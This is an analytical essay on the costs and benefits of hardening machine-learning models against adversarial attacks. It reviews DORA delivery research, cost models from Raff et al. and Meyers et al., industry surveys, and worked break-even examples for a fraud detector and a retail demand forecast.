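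The half-hour gate matters more here than in the second plan because one-step training can collapse, and the gate needs a many-step attack to detect that. For a small image classifier, running all of AutoAttack on 1,000 images takes about nine minutes, which fits in the half hour, so the team doesn't need to risk missing a collapse.

Moving the suite also changes the delivery metrics. A candidate counts as a failed deployment if the team withdraws it from a canary, but not if it fails before release. The faster plan has a shorter lead time but probably a higher change fail rate, even if the same candidates fail. A team that reports only lead time will make the plan look better than it is.

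### What DORA found about security and speed

DORA's recent work contains little about this trade-off, and its *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) has no chapter on security. Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, reports that using AI in software development improves throughput but often reduces stability. That finding concerns developers who use AI tools, not teams that defend models. The 2025 edition is also less useful for judging a team's speed because, as RedMonk (2025) explains, it no longer sorts teams into low, medium, high and elite performers. The latest report listed in DORA's *Get better at getting better* covers the financial return on AI-assisted development.

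DORA (2022) found that security controls on the software supply chain improved delivery performance, but only in teams with well-established continuous integration. These controls include recording which source code a program was built from and how it was built. The condition seems plausible, because a team without automated builds has to do each check by hand rather than add it to a process it already runs.

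The same research found that teams with strong security practices were 1.6 times as likely to have high organisational performance as teams with weak ones. That measure covers the whole organisation, so the result doesn't show that security work makes releases faster. Teams with weak practices also had 1.4 times the odds of high burnout, which means their burnout rate was less than 1.4 times as high. If 20% of teams with strong practices had high burnout, for example, about 26% of teams with weak practices would.

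These are associations in survey answers, and DORA's results suggest a common cause. Organisations with high trust and little blame were more likely to adopt new security practices, and they also tended to perform better. Such a culture could lead to both even if the security practices had no effect on performance.

Datadog, which sells monitoring and security software, also reports a correlation between better delivery performance and stronger security. Faster delivery could be the cause of the stronger security, because a team that can release quickly can also install security fixes quickly. An older version of DORA's Core Model lists early security work among the capabilities that predict delivery performance, but that does not establish that the security work improves delivery.

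According to DORA's summary of its 2019 research, heavyweight approval processes harm performance. In the third plan, waiting one day for two people to sign off would add more than five times as much delay as the hardening and the gate together. A team can reserve human approval for failed gates and unusual changes, and let routine releases pass automatically.

None of these results come from teams that ran adversarial training or robustness gates. A typical supply-chain check takes seconds or minutes, while adversarial training can take many hours, so the results may not apply to these defences. A team could get better evidence by introducing the defences for some of its models first and comparing their lead times and failures with those of its other models over the same months.

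### The case against hardening

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies have no immediate need for robust models, because other changes to a system can reduce the risk at lower cost. Their argument starts with a simple cost model. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost through hardening. Every attack fools the ordinary model. The hardened model gets attacked inputs wrong only as often as any others. If c_a is the cost of an error on an attack and c_n the cost of any other error, hardening breaks even when

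c_a·p·(A − z) = c_n·(1 − p)·z

The left side is the loss avoided on attacks, and the right side is the cost of extra mistakes on ordinary inputs. When the two kinds of error cost the same, this simplifies to

A·p = z

If a model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacks, hardening is worthwhile only when the robust model is at least 94.05% accurate, a loss of at most 0.95 percentage points.

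Image classifiers often lose far more accuracy than that. PGD training lowers accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 12.6 points, so more than 13% of all inputs would have to be attacks before its benefit outweighed that loss.

If hardening also costs D per prediction, the break-even cost of an error is

c = D / (A·p − z)

Suppose hardening costs $1,000 a week for a million predictions, or $0.001 each, and lowers accuracy by half a percentage point. If the model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, hardening pays for itself when an error costs more than about 22 cents. If accuracy times the attack rate (A·p) is smaller than the accuracy lost (z), hardening cannot pay for itself, however much an error costs. The paper's equation for hardening that lowers accuracy has a sign error, but the result follows from its first formula.

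Raff and colleagues acknowledge that an error on an attack can cost much more than an ordinary one. A customer who gets a loan by mistake may return the money, or a court can order repayment, but a fraudster may already have moved the money to a country that won't cooperate. If an error on an attack costs 100 times as much, the break-even attack rate in the CIFAR-10 example falls from 13% to about 0.15%.

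The researchers then rate how realistic different attacks are, using their own judgement rather than measured attack rates. They consider evasion, which means fooling a finished model, realistic when the attacker has limited knowledge of the model. They consider most white-box attacks impractical because someone with that much access usually has an easier way to do harm. For example, a person who can alter a hospital's scans undetected could probably change the diagnosis in the patient's record.

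### Cheaper changes to the system

Some alternatives reduce the number of people who can attack. A service can require a payment card or an access key before it accepts requests, or combine the model with rules that are hard to evade at the same time as the model. For poisoning, the team can digitally sign each training example and its label so that any later change to either can be detected. This does not help if the example was already malicious when signed.

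Raff and colleagues also suggest retraining often enough that attacks expire. They cite an earlier study, co-written by Raff, in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for white-box attackers. Fast pipelines get this benefit without extra work, but it is limited. If an attacker has five independent attacks that each work a third of the time, at least one will work about 87% of the time.

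The paper reviews eight incidents and demonstrations that others have presented as real-world attacks:

| Case | What happened | Remedy proposed in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Cylance antivirus | Text copied from the product's list of trusted software made malicious files look harmless | Robust machine learning |
| Translation service | Researchers copied a model for one pair of languages | None: copying every pair would take more than 5,000 such attacks |
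| Facial-recognition service | A configuration mistake exposed code and training data | Store the original data offline, give only "match" or "no match", and harden as a second defence |
| Adversarial hat | A printed patch hid the wearer's identity from a face recogniser | Crop the image or vary the threshold |
| Proofpoint spam filter | Attackers copied the model using data in email headers | None in particular: other parts of the filter still worked |
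| Chinese tax office | Criminals used stolen photos and deepfakes to claim $77 million | Register people in person and issue cryptographic keys |
| Search engine | Google accused Microsoft's Bing of copying its results | None |
| Speaker verification | Researchers played a sound that made the system accept the wrong voice | Accept only registered phones |

The tax-office case supports the argument well, because a face recogniser with adversarial training might still accept a convincing deepfake, whereas a cryptographic key does not depend on what the person looks like.

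The Cylance case is the clearest exception. Antivirus software runs on customers' computers, so an attacker can buy a copy and study it for as long as he likes. Restricting access would defeat the purpose of the product. Raff and colleagues conclude that robust models help most in such cases, or after a break-in has exposed the model. They also recommend that governments and their suppliers, banks, and companies whose models are built into other firms' products treat robustness as a priority. (Raff works for CrowdStrike, which sells software of this kind.)

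### What the argument leaves out

The attack rate p is the hardest number in the model to estimate, and public incidents are a poor guide to it. Companies miss many successful attacks and have little reason to publish the ones they find. Of the eight cases, only the tax fraud is confirmed to have made criminals money. That could mean attacks on models are rare or that few become public.

The rate can also change once a company acts on the paper's advice, because closing the easier routes gives attackers more reason to try the model. Raff and colleagues accept this. They expect that if a company improves only its ordinary security, an adversarial attack will eventually become the easiest way in, so they advise keeping robustness on the long-term plan.

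The paper estimates that robust training takes 100 to more than 1,000 times the computation of ordinary training, which is too high for current methods. Ten-step PGD takes at most 11 times as much, and one-step methods take about twice as much. Hardening therefore takes less computation than the paper implies, especially for a small model.

Other assumptions in the model favour hardening. Real attacks sometimes fail against ordinary models, and even the best hardened models in the CIFAR-10 benchmark failed on about half of the attacked images. Hardening also reduces accuracy, however little the training costs. The paper gives good reasons to try simpler controls first, but weaker reasons to assume that the remaining risk is small.

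### What attackers and defenders pay

Meyers, Reza Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues (2024), in *A Cost-Aware Approach to Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, compared the cost of training a model with the cost of attacking it. They calculated each cost as the time taken multiplied by the hourly price of the hardware:

cost = price per hour × hours used

The researchers rented three kinds of Nvidia graphics card from Google Cloud at December 2023 prices: a V100 at $2.55 an hour, a P100 at $1.60 and an L4 at $0.81. The project had a budget of $1,000. On each card, they trained one network design 1,000 times for each of three image datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They varied settings such as the learning rate and the number of epochs, then ran a one-step attack on 100 images.

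Attacks that reduced accuracy to the level of random guessing often cost less per image than training, and at most about the same. Training also needs far more images. If the cost per image were the same, training once on the 48,000 CIFAR-10 images used in the experiments would cost 480 times as much as attacking 100. Meyers also argues in his thesis that attackers have a computational advantage because the time an attack needs often grows only in proportion to the number of examples.

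The study did not test adversarial training, so it does not show how much hardening would raise the attacker's cost. The increase in computing cost may be too small to matter. An attack with 50 steps costs about 50 times as much as an attack with one, but 50 times a fraction of a cent is still very little. Even the attack on a diffusion defence that took an hour and a half per image would cost only a few dollars an image at rental prices like these.

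Comparing the computation used by defender and attacker is therefore a poor test of whether a defence is worthwhile. A single training run by the defender serves millions of predictions. For an attacker, getting access, keeping the altered input useful and avoiding detection are often harder than supplying the computation. The experiments assumed a white-box attacker who already had access to the model, and did not measure how much harder rate limits and account checks can make an attack.

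Meyers and colleagues also found that the choice of card changed a model's estimated survival time under attack by only about 20% in either direction. They recommend the L4, reporting 20% longer survival and a 75% lower cost than the V100, but the saving is 68% at their own hourly prices. It is unclear whether the card itself made the models more robust, because the L4 runs tested a defence that reduces the precision of the input, and slower predictions alone can lengthen survival time. It makes sense to compare the total cost of a training run on several cards, since a cheaper card may be good enough for small images.

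### Which attacks companies meet

Interviews from before today's language-model products are now mainly of historical interest. In 2020, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, in *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, asked 28 organisations which attack on their models would affect them most. Ten chose poisoning, six chose model theft and only two chose adversarial examples. (The published answers add up to 29, although each organisation could choose only one.)

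These answers describe people's fears rather than attacks they had experienced. One security analyst called attacks on models "futuristic" and named targeted phishing emails and malware as the main threats. Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer about tools, 22 lacked the right ones to secure their models. Only six of the 28 were ready to assign staff to the problem. Most of the sample worked in security-sensitive fields and none were start-ups, so the average company was probably even less prepared. Raff and colleagues cite studies from 2021 and 2022 in which most practitioners were still unfamiliar with the subject.

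In their 2025 review, however, they looked specifically for a real black-box example of poisoning and found none. Microsoft's Tay chatbot, which learned from messages on Twitter in 2016, does show that people can poison a model by hand when it learns from them directly.

Recent company reports, such as those of Sangfor's 15 new threats in two months and Cloudflare's five-minute updates, describe the companies' own traffic and don't give a general attack rate. Both companies sell security products that attract attackers, and many of Sangfor's "threats" were new kinds of forbidden request that needed no technical skill. The reports do suggest that a public language model or bot detector faces regular attacks, but there is much less evidence that other models do.

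A team can get better evidence by auditing its own service. If people check 3,000 randomly chosen predictions and find no attacks, the rule of three puts the attack rate below about 0.1%. Raff and colleagues recommend such audits for every model, even if the team isn't worried about attackers.

### A break-even rule

A defence is worth its cost if the loss it avoids in a period is greater than everything it costs in that period:

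N·(s₀ − s₁)·L > training + serving + false alarms + delay

Here N is the number of attacks, s₀ the share that succeed without the defence, s₁ the share that succeed with it, and L the average loss from a successful attack. Training includes testing and staff time. False alarms include any other mistakes the defence causes on ordinary inputs. Delay is the cost of keeping the old model in production longer.

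The rule uses measured attack success rates, whereas Raff and colleagues assume that every attack on an ordinary model works. The rule also separates costs incurred once per release from those that grow with the number of requests. For example, the serving cost of a two-stage prompt screen depends on how much traffic reaches the second stage.

### A public fraud model

Suppose a payment company retrains a fraud-detection model every week. Anyone with a card can submit payments, so criminals can keep trying until a fraudulent one goes through. The company is considering the one-step training and test plan that adds 4.5 hours to lead time. All the figures here are invented.

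The model checks a million payments a week, of which 500 are deliberate attempts to evade it. Hardening cuts the share of these attempts that succeed from 40% to 25%, which stops 75 more frauds a week. Each successful fraud costs $300, so hardening saves $22,500 a week.

| Weekly cost | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training and tests | 16.5 hours of computing at $10, plus $2,000 of staff time | $2,165 |
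| Serving | One added input check | $100 |
| False alarms | 1,000 more blocked payments at $5 each | $5,000 |
| Delay | 4.5 hours at $50 | $225 |
| Total | | $7,490 |

Hardening is worthwhile because it saves about $15,000 a week after costs. Computing accounts for only $165 of the cost, so even a tenfold increase would not change the decision. False alarms matter much more, because the defence would cost more than it saved if the share of payments affected by extra alarms rose from 0.1% to above 0.4%. The team should measure false alarms in a shadow run before it spends time making training cheaper.

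The slower plan, with ten-step PGD, would have to stop about nine more frauds a week to justify its extra computing and delay, which means lowering the success rate from 25% to about 23%. On images, the best one-step methods come within half a percentage point of PGD's robust accuracy, so the slower plan would probably not be worthwhile here unless the results on fraud data were very different.

The order in which the company adds controls also matters. Suppose it first requires customers to confirm unusual payments by phone, and this stops 70% of the frauds that hardening would have stopped. Hardening would then save only $6,750 a week, which is less than it costs. Raff and colleagues have this kind of substitution in mind. The phone check has its own costs, such as lost sales when customers give up on a purchase.

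The number of attacks is likely to be the least certain input. At these costs, hardening breaks even at about 167 attempts a week, or 0.017% of payments. An audit of 3,000 payments that found no attacks would still be consistent with up to 1,000 attempts a week, so it could not show whether the rate is below break-even. To show that, the company would need to check about 18,000 payments and find no attacks. Confirmed fraud reports would probably be a cheaper source of evidence.

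An average can also hide a rare but very large loss. A company may sensibly pay for a defence that fails the rule if one successful attack could bankrupt it or injure someone, or if the law requires the defence.

### An internal demand forecast

Now suppose a retailer uses a model to predict next week's sales and order stock. It retrains the model every night on its own sales records, and only staff see the forecasts. An outsider cannot submit inputs directly and would gain little from a wrong forecast.

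Suppose somebody tries to manipulate the forecast once in ten years, hardening reduces the chance of success from 50% to 10%, and a success costs $50,000 in unsold stock. The expected saving is then about $40 a week. The computing alone would cost more than that, and even slightly worse forecasts could cost far more through empty shelves or wasted food.

The retailer should spend its effort on ordinary controls, such as limiting who can change the sales records, checking each night's data for impossible values, and asking a person to approve unusually large orders. These controls also catch typing errors and broken software, which are much more likely than an attack.

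The answer could change if the model's inputs did. A retailer that starts using website visits or online reservations to predict demand lets outsiders influence the forecast. A competitor could fake demand with automated visits, or a supplier could place reservations and cancel them later. Even then, the first remedy would probably be to count only paid orders or limit how far these signals can move the forecast.
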